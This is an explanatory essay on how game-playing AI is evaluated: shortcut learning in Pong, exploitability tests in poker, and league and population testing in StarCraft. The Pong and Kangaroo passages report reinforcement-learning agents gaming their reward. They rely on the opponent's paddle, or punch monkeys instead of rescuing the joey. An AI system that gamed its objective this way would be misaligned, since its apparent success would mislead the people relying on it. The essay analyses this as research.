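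Winning policies may use different shortcuts. Before a kill shot, the script's paddle seemed to matter as little as the ball in the maps that Greydanus and colleagues made. Unless the network was relying on its memory of the paddle, it was probably using another shortcut, such as repeating a memorised sequence. That would be harder in the version of Pong that Delfosse and colleagues used, where a quarter of the time the game repeats the player's previous action instead of taking the new one.

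### Changing the opponent in training

Neuwirth and Riley (2021), in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, had suspected the shortcut three years earlier. They wrote their own version of Pong and trained small networks against two scripts. One script always followed the ball. The other followed it only when it was moving toward the script's own paddle, and moved up or down at random when the ball was heading for the learner, so its paddle gave no clue to the ball's height when the learner needed one.

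The standard network never scored more than 15 points against the random script, even after 10,000 rounds of training. Networks trained against the script that always followed the ball often reached 21 points after about 6,000 rounds. But those networks did no better than random moves when they played the random script or a person.

Neuwirth and Riley fixed this by increasing the ball's diameter from 2 pixels to 6. With the bigger ball, a network trained against the random script outperformed all their others and could compete with a human. This suggests that the networks had used the shortcut because the ball was hard to see, not because they couldn't learn to follow it. The evidence is rough, since Neuwirth and Riley don't report how many games they compared, but it agrees with the later finding about the flickering ball.

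Another option is to replace the script with a learning opponent. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022), by He, Rammohan and colleagues, compared two kinds of self-play with training against the built-in script for 45 million steps using DQN, a standard method for learning Atari games. In the "Pool" scheme, the learner played a random pick from five of its recent versions. In "Chainer", each learner played its predecessor until it won by an average of more than 15 points, then became the next learner's opponent. The first opponent was the standard DQN policy.

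He and colleagues then froze each policy and trained a new opponent to beat it, a practical way to search for a best response. Against the standard policy, the new opponent was winning by 21 points within about a million steps. The later self-play policies were much harder to beat, and they also beat the standard policy. The last Chainer policy won by an average of 20 points and the last Pool policy by 20.4, with at most slightly more than half as much training as the standard policy. The Pool result is more impressive because the Chainer line began by training against the standard policy.

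To see what the networks had learned, the researchers used a probe, a simple model trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. Here it predicted how high the ball would be when it reached the learner's side. The probe explained 41% of the variation in height for the standard policy, 55% for Pool and 57% for Chainer. On a board 82 pixels high, this corresponds to typical errors of about 17, 15 and 14 pixels. These differences are small compared with the differences in play. The standard network evidently contained some information about where the ball was going, although the probe doesn't show whether this came from the ball or the opponent's paddle.

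### Simplified games and human players

A policy that fails in a harder game may just lack the skill for it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore tested policies on changes that should make a game easier, or at least no harder. They made the changes by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game ran. In their version of Pong, the scripted opponent's paddle stays still whenever the ball is moving towards the learner, so the paddle remains visible but no longer shows where the ball is.

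Each score in the table is the average of a player's results after removing the top and bottom quarters. For humans, these averages are then averaged across people. The first six rows show policies trained on pixels with different methods. The object-mask policy received a picture with the background removed.

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Script's paddle stays still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
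| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO with object masks | 18 | 12 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random moves | −20.6 | −20.6 |

Five of the six pixel-based policies went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA was worse than most at the ordinary game but kept most of its score, so a higher training score did not indicate a sounder way to play. The object-mask policy also held up fairly well. Removing the background may have made the ball easier to follow, much as enlarging the ball did in Neuwirth and Riley's work, but the study did not test this.

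The paper's title makes people look better than their scores do. The participants were bad at Pong in both versions. Even after its score collapsed in the altered game, PPO did about as well as people had in the ordinary one, and IMPALA and the object-mask policy easily outscored people in the altered game. But people adapted better to the change. Their scores rose slightly, while most of the policies' scores fell by 30 points or more.

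Blüml and colleagues found the same pattern in other games. Their final data covered 128 people and 15 games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the ordinary and altered versions for 15 minutes each. People did clearly better in the altered version of 13 games. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, stopping all the traffic raised the average human score from about 18 crossings to 36. DQN's score fell from 27 to zero, although IMPALA's rose from 33 to 35. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her captive joey. When the researchers removed the monkeys and coconuts that threaten her, human scores rose from about 460 to 2,430, while PPO's fell from 13,525 to zero. Delfosse and colleagues had found that policies in this game tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, because this earns more than rescuing the joey, so such a policy has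 nothing to punch once the monkeys are removed.

The comparison favours people in some ways. Everyone played the altered version last, so some of the improvement could come from practice. The example instructions for Freeway also told players that the cars would be stopped, and a trained policy can't use that information. But these advantages can't explain why a policy that crosses the road 27 times in traffic can't cross it when it is empty.

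### Winning with a poor model of Pong

Some programs learn a world model, a network that predicts the next frame from earlier frames and actions. They alternate between playing the real game, improving the model and practising inside the model. A program like this seems more likely to understand Pong, since it has to predict how the ball and paddles move.

In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the models of five such programs separately. They froze each finished model, trained a new policy entirely inside it, and then had it play the real game. If the model was a good simulation of Pong, the new policy should have played about as well as the original.

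| Program | Original policy | New policy trained inside the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the five original policies beat the script comfortably, but none of the new ones did. When the researchers let an unrelated policy control the paddle inside the models, balls vanished or reversed direction for no reason and paddles did not respond properly, though games played by the models' own policies had looked consistent. These results come from one training run per program, but the researchers also tested four of the programs on 26 Atari games, and for each program the new policies did worse in at least 22.

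Lu and colleagues suggest that the models may only need to be accurate near the situations the current policy reaches, because fresh experience keeps correcting them. They tested this by freezing the models partway through training while the policies went on learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER less so and Simulus not at all, while STORM showed no steady pattern, so this is at most part of the explanation. Emphasizing the ball more when training the models improved the policies learned inside four of them, but even the best averaged only −1.

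If understanding Pong means having accurate models of it, as Thórisson and colleagues propose, these programs won while understanding it poorly. I would not go quite that far on this evidence, because the policy is separate from the simulator and may contain knowledge that the simulator lacks.

 A new policy may also learn to profit from the simulator's mistakes, which would make the simulator look worse than it is.

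Zhao and colleagues instead had a language model write the rules of a game in English and turn them into code. The method accepts new code only if it reproduces everything observed so far. In Pong, the resulting controller won 21–0 in each of three games with different openings, without consulting the language model during play. A researcher can read the rules and check whether they rely on the opponent's paddle. The three wins alone are no better evidence of understanding than the kill-shot policy's wins.

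### Did the policy learn the task it was set?

One could reply that nothing went wrong with the policies that used the shortcut. They were rewarded for beating one script, whose paddle was always visible and always followed the ball. Delfosse and colleagues call the result goal misalignment, because they take the real goal to be catching the ball and sending it past the opponent. But the reward didn't depend on how a policy located the ball, and the script's paddle was an excellent guide to its position.

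This is a good defence of the policy as a solution to its training task, but it doesn't show that the policy understood Pong, since its play collapsed when one paddle became invisible. The policy's shortcut of using the script's paddle to find the ball also took little knowledge of the opponent, because it didn't require predicting what the script would do next.

Hiding the script's paddle shows that the policy's play depended on seeing it, which neither a winning record nor an importance map could establish. It doesn't show why, because networks can fail when a picture is unfamiliar, as it is with the paddle missing, even if the change is irrelevant to the game. In Boxing, for instance, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1 when Blüml and colleagues coloured its boxer red. Keeping the script's paddle visible but still is a better test in this respect because every object looks normal, and the readable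 decision tree provides separate evidence for the shortcut. An even more direct test would be to display the script's paddle at a false height. If the learner's paddle moved to the same wrong height, confusion would be an unlikely explanation.

A network that fails a test may still contain information about the ball. The standard DQN network contained some information about where the ball would land, and a little more training with the opponent hidden might be enough for a policy to start using it. Passing a test is also limited evidence. IMPALA kept most of its score in the altered Pong but lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games in the human comparison. The policy that never had access to the script's position could play against an invisible opponent, but that doesn't show whether its steep shots would beat anyone except the script.

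## Poker: beating the field and losing to a best response

He and colleagues tested their Pong policies by freezing each one and training a new opponent to beat it. Poker researchers rely on similar tests because matches between poker programs are a poor measure of how good the programs are.

The usual test game is heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker for two players. Each player gets two private cards, and five public cards appear in three stages. In each of four betting rounds, a player can fold and give up the pot, call the other player's bet, or raise by any amount up to the chips they have. Before the deal, one player must bet a fixed amount called the big blind, and the other must bet half as much. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. A professional hopes to win at least 50 mbb per hand. Someone who folds every hand loses 1,000 mbb in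 one seat and 500 in the other, or 750 on average.

Luck makes match results unreliable, since even 80,000 hands may be too few to separate two players of quite different skill. But some differences would stay hidden however long the match lasted, because a match reveals only the mistakes that the other player exploits. Suppose one rock-paper-scissors player chooses uniformly at random, and another plays rock 98% of the time and paper and scissors 1% each. They tie on average, but an opponent who always plays paper breaks even against the first and wins an average of 0.97 points a round against the second. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) use a similar example in *DeepStack* to explain why they did not judge their poker program by its matches against other programs.

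### Local best response

The obvious solution is to calculate each program's exploitability, but no-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, far too many for anyone to compute an exact best response. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, proposed a cheap substitute called local best response. It needs access to the program's strategy, so that it can look up how often the program would take each action with any given hand. It then plays ordinary hands against the program as follows:

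1. At the start of a hand, it treats every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely. It can see its own two cards, which leaves 1,225 possible pairs.
2. Each time the program acts, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would have acted that way with that pair. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the program raises nine times as often with two aces as with a seven and a two, a raise makes the aces nine times as likely relative to the weaker hand as they were before.
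3. On its own turn, it considers folding, calling and a short list of bets. For each bet, it works out how often the program would fold and which hands the program would keep.
4. It values each option as if nobody would bet again after the program's reply, and picks the best one.

Folding counts as zero. The value of a bet b is

value(b) = f·P + (1 − f)·[w(P + b) − (1 − w)(c + b)]

where P is the pot, c is the amount needed to call, f is the chance that the program folds, and w is the chance of winning against the hands that the program keeps.

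For example, suppose the pot is 200 chips, there is nothing to call, and local best response has a 40% chance of having the best hand at the end. Not betting is worth 0.4 × 200 = 80 chips. If local best response bets 200, the program folds 60% of the time, and local best response beats the remaining hands 25% of the time. The bet is then worth 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 400 − 0.75 × 200) = 100 chips, so local best response bets even though it probably has the worse hand.

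The result is only a lower bound on exploitability. Local best response plays legal poker, so on average it can't win more than a true best response would, but it can win much less. Lisý and Bowling tried it on a player who calls every bet, with 200 big blinds each. The best response is to wait until all the cards are out and then bet everything if the chance of winning is above 50%, which earns about 50 big blinds a hand. Local best response earned only 34, because it bet everything as soon as its chances passed 50%. When they made it hold off until the last two betting rounds, it earned 49.

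### Programs that did worse than folding

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Slumbot and Act1 finished second and third in 2016, when the top three were close, with margins under 24 mbb a hand in every match between them. The other two were the University of Alberta's Hyperborean programs from 2013 and 2014. The table shows the most that local best response won from each program across the settings they tried, along with DeepStack's result from Moravčík and colleagues.

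| Program | Local best response's winnings (mbb a hand) |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot | 4,020 |
| Act1 | 3,302 |
| Folding every hand | 750 |
| DeepStack | −383 |

All four competition programs lost more than three big blinds a hand, over four times as much as they would have lost by always folding. Lisý and Bowling did not test the 2016 winner, Baby Tartanian8, but expected it to be highly exploitable too.

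Most of the losses came from the way these programs simplified the game. Their developers had solved a smaller version of hold'em, with only a few bet sizes and a shared strategy for similar hands. Local best response won 4,020 mbb from Slumbot using only pot-sized and all-in bets, which such smaller versions almost always include, so unfamiliar bets can't explain much of the loss. The programs had a gap in their knowledge of the game because they treated hands as equivalent when they were not.

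It is less clear how much this gap mattered against ordinary opponents. Claudico, an earlier program that also relied on a simplified game, lost to a team of professionals in 2015 by 91 mbb a hand. Poker players considered that a huge margin, but the losses in the table are far larger. Professionals have to work out a program's habits from its play, whereas local best response can look up the program's exact strategy. Its model of poker is crude, though, since it assumes that the betting is about to stop.

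The test is also a poor way to rank programs, because it gives only a lower bound on each program's exploitability, and the gap between two bounds depends on the test's settings. Moravčík and colleagues describe Act1 as 1,300 mbb less exploitable than Slumbot, although the two were nearly even in direct play. But when Lisý and Bowling allowed 56 bet sizes in every round, local best response won three times as much from Act1 as from Slumbot.

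### DeepStack

Each time DeepStack has to act, it computes a new solution for the next part of the hand instead of looking up a stored strategy for a simplified game. It uses neural networks to estimate how much each possible set of private cards would be worth later in the hand. Moravčík and colleagues trained these networks on millions of randomly generated poker situations. DeepStack still considers only a few bet sizes, but it does not group hands together when choosing what to do.

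In late 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won by 486 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, after a correction for luck. Eleven of the professionals finished the full 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Local best response, a method for testing how exploitable a strategy is, lost to DeepStack by more than 350 mbb per hand under every setting the researchers tried.

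DeepStack could still have weaknesses despite this result, as Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge. Lisý and Bowling had tested another program that distinguished every hand but was built around very few bet sizes. When local best response used only those sizes, it lost 536 mbb a hand, although an exact best response under the same restriction would have won 90. When local best response could use other sizes, it won 2,403. So a program can beat local best response under one setting and lose heavily to it under another. DeepStack beat it under several settings, which is better evidence, but a test that looked further ahead might still find a weakness.

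### Learned best responses

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb designed for poker. Timbers and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a frozen copy of the program. Before each move, the attacker samples cards the program might hold, in proportion to their true probability given the program's strategy, and searches through what could happen next. Neural networks guide the search and estimate how promising each position is.

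In a simplified form of hold'em, the learned attacker won 99% of the maximum possible amount from a player who acted at random, while local best response won 65%. Against a player who always called, the attacker won only 69%, while local best response won 99%. Local best response has an unusual advantage here because it assumes nobody will bet again, which fits a player who never bets. Taking the better of the two results gives a tighter bound than either method alone.

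A learned attacker may also fail for reasons unrelated to the program's strength. Timbers and colleagues attacked a chess program at different stages of its training. The attacker beat the version from 50,000 training steps but not those from 100,000 steps or more, even though the program was still fairly weak by chess standards. They believe the attacker never won by chance, so it had no successes to learn from. A successful attack proves that a program has a weakness, but an attacker may miss a weakness that exists. This also matters for Go, where researchers have trained adversaries against much stronger programs.

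### Money left on the table

Many poker players would object to using exploitability as the main measure of skill. They play to win money, and most of it comes from opponents' mistakes. Good players pride themselves on noticing these mistakes and adjusting to them. They bluff more against someone who folds too often and stop bluffing someone who never folds, whereas a player at equilibrium would play the same way against both.

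Equilibrium play can win much less from a weak opponent than a best response would. Timbers and colleagues tested a program very close to equilibrium against a poorly trained one in Leduc poker, a miniature game with six cards. The weak program was slightly more exploitable than a player choosing at random, but the near-equilibrium program won only 30% of what a best response would have won from it. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, the figure was 87%, which suggests that equilibrium play exploits some mistakes far more fully than others.

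The case for equilibrium play is that it requires no knowledge of the opponent. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, stresses that in a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy and plays both seats equally often can't lose on average to anyone. This guarantee disappears with three or more players, which is how people usually play poker. Even with two players, it guarantees only that the player won't lose on average, and a professional who only broke even against beginners would be doing badly.

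### Exploiting an opponent without losing too much

A player can pursue some of the extra money while limiting the risk, as the hedged strategy did against opponent A, who overplays rock in rock-paper-scissors. Johanson and colleagues call such a strategy a restricted Nash response. The player finds it by solving an altered game in which the opponent must follow the player's model of them with probability p. Raising p from 0 to 1 moves the strategy from equilibrium play to a best response to the model.

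Against A, the resulting strategy changes at two values of p:

| p | Player's strategy | Average gain against A | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Uniformly random | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 1/4 | 1 |

Moving from the second strategy to the third increases the gain by only 1/12 but the possible loss by 2/3, so the player should be very sure of the model before playing paper every time. It is hard to be that sure in poker because players see each other's cards only in hands that end without a fold. A model built from a few hundred hands may therefore be badly wrong in most situations.

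Safe exploitation sets a stricter limit. Whatever the opponent does, the player's expected result over the whole match must never fall below the value of the game. The computer scientists Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed that a player can still exploit opponents within this limit, even though any departure from equilibrium could lose. Some mistakes cost the opponent money even against equilibrium play, and the player can risk as much as the opponent has already given away through them.

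Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no such mistakes, since a uniformly random player breaks even against everything. But suppose the game had a fourth move, "nothing", which lost to the other three. If the opponent played it once while the player chose at random among rock, paper and scissors, the player would be one point ahead. The player could then try paper for a round, lose at most that point, and go back to playing at random. In a card game, the player can safely risk only what the opponent's mistakes were worth on average. Risking winnings from lucky cards as well would be unsafe, because the same luck could have gone the other way.

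Both methods require the player to know the opponent well enough to see a mistake and the game well enough to work out how much a wrong guess would lose. The competition programs in the 2016 test took large risks for no gain, because their weaknesses came from errors about the game rather than bets on a particular opponent.

### Two even card players, 28 points apart

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) compared head-to-head results with those of a learned attack in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game that researchers created for AI competitions. The game's champion, ByteRL, picks each move with a neural network and does not search ahead. Rubin trained a network to imitate the runner-up and then added search. The resulting program generates many possible sets of hidden cards, evaluates plans for its whole turn, and chooses the plan with the best average position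 after the opponent's reply.

One version of this program was about evenly matched with ByteRL, winning 50.5% of their games. Rubin then froze both programs and trained an attacker against each. The attackers' win rates levelled off at 90.1% against ByteRL but only 61.9% against the program that searched.

These percentages are again lower bounds, because they measure how often one training method learned to win. Search may make a program's mistakes rarer, or it may make them harder for this type of attacker to find. Rubin also ran only one attack per program, and the settings differed between the two tests. In the attack, the searching program was given the opponent's deck and sampled 16 sets of hidden cards per decision. In the games against ByteRL, it was not given the deck and sampled 64. When Rubin attacked a version that was given the deck and sampled 64 sets, the attacker won 69.3%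 of its games. The 28-point gap is therefore only rough, but even the smaller gap of 21 points would be hard to predict from an even match. The attacker won well over half its games with either number of samples, so the searching program was still quite exploitable.

### Ataraxos and the Stratego champion

Researchers can also ask a human expert to look for weaknesses. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) did this with Ataraxos, their program for the board game Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. The pieces can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways, so nobody could list every arrangement and update the probability of each, as local best response does with 1,225 poker hands.

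Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost one and drew four. The researchers told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt to him, so he could keep using any weakness he found. They paid him a fixed fee plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Vincent de Boer, another former world champion, thought the fixed strategy was a large handicap for Ataraxos.

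These conditions make the result more informative than an ordinary match. DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program from DeepMind, won 42 of 50 games on a website in 2022, but its opponents did not know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for a trick that would work repeatedly against a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

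Niemeijer's match measures how much weakness one outstanding player could find in 20 games. It doesn't measure exploitability, because he couldn't look up Ataraxos's strategy or practise against it millions of times. The professionals who beat Claudico by 91 mbb also probably found only some of its weaknesses. Still, if Ataraxos had a weakness as simple as being unable to deal with a crouching opponent, Niemeijer would have had a good chance of finding it.

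Sokota and colleagues also found an exploit inside their own program, Ataraxos. Before each move, the program samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces and plays out continuations in which its own network controls both sides. A penalty keeps its final choice close to what the network would have played without search. When the researchers removed the penalty, the program's rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, well below the 2,095 it achieved with no search. The search had been choosing moves that worked against the network's own quirks, which other opponents did not share. Search helps only if the simulated opponent resembles the real one, or if something keeps the program from relying too much on that resemblance.

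### Does low exploitability show understanding?

A player who knows nothing about rock-paper-scissors can reach zero exploitability by choosing at random. Random play doesn't work in poker. In the simplified hold'em that Timbers and colleagues used, a random player was far more exploitable than one who folded every hand. To be hard to exploit, a poker player has to judge which hands to play, how much to bet and how often to bluff, including in situations that no previous opponent has created. Knowing the game means being able to make these judgments, so low exploitability is good evidence of knowledge, and better than any list of defeated opponents.

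Whether such knowledge amounts to understanding depends partly on how the player produces its moves. Cepheus, a 2015 program that essentially solved a smaller form of hold'em with fixed bet sizes, stores its strategy in 11 terabytes. Its play is almost impossible to exploit, but Block would say it only looks up answers. DeepStack has a stronger claim to understanding because it works out what to do in each new situation from general estimates of what hands are worth.

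A highly exploitable player may still understand something about the game. Slumbot came second in its competition, and its mistakes about similar hands were too subtle for the other programs to exploit much. Its result against local best response shows that its knowledge had gaps that those matches had not revealed.

Low exploitability is also no evidence that a policy knows anything about its opponent. DeepStack's strategy does not change with the person it is playing, so it would keep bluffing against someone who never folds. It would probably still win, but most poker players would think that anyone who kept doing this did not understand why people bluff.

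## StarCraft and card games: testing against a population of opponents

A best response measures the most a policy could lose, but in most games nobody can compute one, and few real opponents play like one. Many researchers instead train and test policies against a large collection of opponents. The result then depends on which opponents they include and how they combine the scores.

### AlphaStar's league

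StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, mostly out of each other's sight. Each player chooses one of three races, which have different units, and most plans have a counter. In 2019, DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top human league, with all three races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players.

AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games, which was enough to beat most players. DeepMind then improved it with reinforcement learning, but plain self-play can cycle through the same strategies. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors program that favours rock. Its successor learns to favour paper, the next scissors, and the one after that rock again. Each version beats the one before, but none is better at the game. A common remedy is fictitious self-play, in which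 the program plays against a mixture of all its past versions. DeepMind found that even this did not produce strong StarCraft players.

It therefore trained a league of 12 networks for 44 days. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe three kinds of network, which differ mainly in whom they play:

- The three main agents, one for each race, try to beat everyone. They play most often against the opponents that give them the most trouble, and also against current main agents.
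- The three main exploiters play only against the current main agents.
- The six league exploiters play against past players from the whole league, which rewards them for finding weaknesses that many of those players share.

The training procedure regularly added frozen copies of the networks to the league, creating almost 900 players in total. It also periodically reset the exploiters to the network that imitated humans, so that they would look for new weaknesses.

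A main exploiter is rewarded only for beating the main agents, so its policy may be useless against anyone else. Suppose it learns an early attack that most competent players would easily repel. If a main agent keeps losing to that attack, the agent has a weakness, which it can learn to fix by playing more games against the exploiter. DeepMind compares the exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing the player's flaws. An exploiter's wins are good evidence of what the main agent doesn't know, but poor evidence that the exploiter understands StarCraft.

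To test whether the exploiters helped, Vinyals and colleagues trained smaller leagues on a single map, with Protoss playing Protoss. They rated the main agents on games against a separate set of test agents, using Elo, a system that predicts who will win from the difference between two ratings. They also compared whole leagues using relative population performance, which lets each league choose its best mixture of players against the other.

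| League | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| All three kinds | 1,824 | 62% |

A gap of 284 Elo points corresponds to winning about 84% of games, so the exploiters seem to have helped a lot. The Elo column is better evidence that they improved the main agents, because the other column rates the whole league and some of its increase may come from the exploiters' own play.

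Main agents trained by plain self-play forgot how to beat some of their past versions, but this hardly affected their Elo. They reached 1,519 Elo, only 21 points below agents that also practised against past versions. But their win rate against the past version they did worst against averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the other agents.

During the full training run, the main agents also improved against opponents that were kept out of training and followed particular human strategies. This is better evidence of general skill than wins inside the league. AlphaStar played humans anonymously online, so they had little chance to find a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that its rating does not directly measure how well it would withstand such exploitation. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

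### Crossing separately trained pairs

Two programs that learn together may come to depend on each other's habits. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with joint policy correlation:

1. Train two players together, then repeat the whole run several times, changing only the random seed.
2. Have every first player play with every second player, including those from other runs, and record the average combined score.
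3. Calculate D, the average for pairs that trained together, and O, the average for pairs that did not.
4. Calculate the proportional loss, (D − O) / D.

For example, three runs might produce these made-up scores:

| | Player 2 from run 1 | Player 2 from run 2 | Player 2 from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from run 1 | 30 | 18 | 22 |
| Player 1 from run 2 | 20 | 28 | 19 |
| Player 1 from run 3 | 21 | 20 | 32 |

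The pairs that trained together are on the diagonal and average 30. The other six pairs average 20, so the loss is (30 − 20) / 30, or about 33%. Someone who tested only the original pairs would see three successful runs and miss this loss.

Lanctot and colleagues found losses at least this large in laser tag, where each player sees only part of a small map and scores by hitting the other with a beam of light. A player who is hit returns to a starting point but loses no points, so the combined score can rise or fall. The last column shows the loss when the researchers instead trained policies against mixtures of earlier policies.

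| Laser tag map | Trained together | Crossed | Loss | Loss after training against mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Small 3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Small 4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |

These losses are striking because the unfamiliar opponents had learned the same game on the same map by the same method. The losses were much smaller in two other games, 0.3% when players collected apples and 2.2% when they walked to separate destinations, presumably because these games need little coordination.

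Policies that score only one point with everybody lose nothing when they are paired differently, so a small loss doesn't show that a policy is good. It also doesn't show that the policy could cope with a person or a different kind of program, because policies trained by the same method may share a weakness. In a zero-sum game the combined score is always zero, so researchers have to compare each player's own scores instead.

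Lanctot and colleagues also tried their method in Leduc poker. Policies trained against mixtures of opponents won more from fixed opponents than policies trained by a form of fictitious self-play, but they were more exploitable, meaning that a best response could win more from them. Training against a varied population had apparently made them better at profiting from other players' mistakes.

### Keeping weak opponents from inflating a score

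A policy's average result can improve just because someone adds opponents that it beats. Elo ratings have the same problem. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposes Nash averaging to prevent this.

Suppose three programs called Rock, Paper and Scissors beat each other in the usual cycle, with the favourite winning 99% of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds of winning, which is about 4.6 for the favourite and −4.6 for the other program. Each program has one good match-up and one bad one, so all three average zero. Adding an exact copy of Paper gives Scissors a second good match-up and Rock a second bad one. Averaged over the four programs, counting zero for a program against itself, Scissors rises to 4.6 / 4 = 1.15 and Rock falls to −1.15. Scissors now looks like the best program, although no program's play has changed.

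Nash averaging starts from a game in which two people each choose a program to play for them. It scores each program by its average result against an opponent drawn from an equilibrium of that game. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads probability most evenly across the programs. With three programs, each has probability 1/3. When the copy of Paper is added, Rock and Scissors stay at 1/3 each, and the two copies of Paper get 1/6 each. Scissors now scores (1/6 + 1/6) × 4.6 − 1/3 × 4.6 = 0, the same as before.

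Under this method, a program that loses to every other program gets no weight, because nobody would choose it. Adding a hundred such programs would leave the other programs' scores unchanged, and a policy can't raise its score by learning to beat them.

Cycles also occur among strong Go programs. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, one version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of their games, the second beat the program Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first in 60% of their games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of these three match-ups.

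Balduzzi and colleagues also applied Nash averaging to published results for 20 players on 54 Atari games, with one side choosing the player and the other choosing the game. Human players tied with the best programs. The researchers concluded that programs had appeared to surpass people because the benchmark contained too many games that suited programs.

The method can't correct for missing opponents, so a policy's score will not reflect a blind spot that nobody in the collection can exploit. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that ignoring duplicates also leaves researchers no way to give more weight to the tasks they care about. Someone choosing a poker program to play against beginners would want results against beginners to count for a lot, but Nash averaging may give them no weight. According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), an earlier extension of the method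 to games with more than two players does not guarantee that adding copies leaves the scores unchanged.

### Are the strongest players easier to rank?

Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top hypothesis is that most cycles occur among players of middling skill and few among strong players. If that is true, researchers would need fewer opponents to test strong players.

To measure non-transitivity, they find an equilibrium among all the strategies in a collection. The strategies used in that equilibrium form the top cluster, and they repeat the process with the rest until none are left. A large cluster means that players at that level need many different styles to avoid losing predictably to some opponent. For most of their games, they created about 1,000 programs by varying how thoroughly each one searched, and included some that tried to lose. The largest clusters were at middle skill levels.

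They then simulated training by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with a program that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through the same programs. Populations above a certain size, which depended on the game, nearly always reached the strongest program. This supports using leagues, especially early in training, when the players are mediocre.

The evidence comes mostly from tiny games, such as tic-tac-toe and Go on a 3-by-3 board. The only large game was StarCraft, for which Czarnecki and colleagues used the players in AlphaStar's league. They warn that the shape they found there may reflect AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft itself. The league's earliest players look almost as if they were trying to lose, because later players trained to beat them and the early players never trained to defend themselves.

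Records of human play offer some independent support. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* found that it persisted under different measures of strength. But the pattern does not hold in Blotto, where players divide a fixed number of units among several fields. There, the clusters keep growing towards the top, because strong players have to mix more and more arrangements. Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, seems to behave similarly. Even if cycles are rarer at the top, one may still be enough to defeat a champion, as when KataGo lost games to an adversary that amateurs can beat.

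### Robust against whom?

Training against one fixed opponent had a less clear-cut effect in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) than in Street Fighter and Pong, where it produced narrow policies. Big 2 is a card game in which four players race to get rid of their cards. Patwa trained policies against their current selves, against saved earlier versions, or only against a script called Smart, using learning algorithms that included PPO and Monte Carlo Q. Each policy played 1,000 games against three copies of each of three scripts, so a player no better than its opponents would win 25%.

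| Training | Wins against Random | Wins against Greedy | Wins against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, current self-play | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO, saved versions | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| PPO, Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q, current self-play | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Monte Carlo Q, saved versions | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q, Smart only | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

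Current self-play did best throughout, even against Smart, the only opponent the Smart-only policies had trained against. Patwa suggests that Smart's predictable play exposed the learner to too few kinds of position. With unlimited training, a policy that played only Smart should learn a best response to it, but these runs took less than a day on a laptop.

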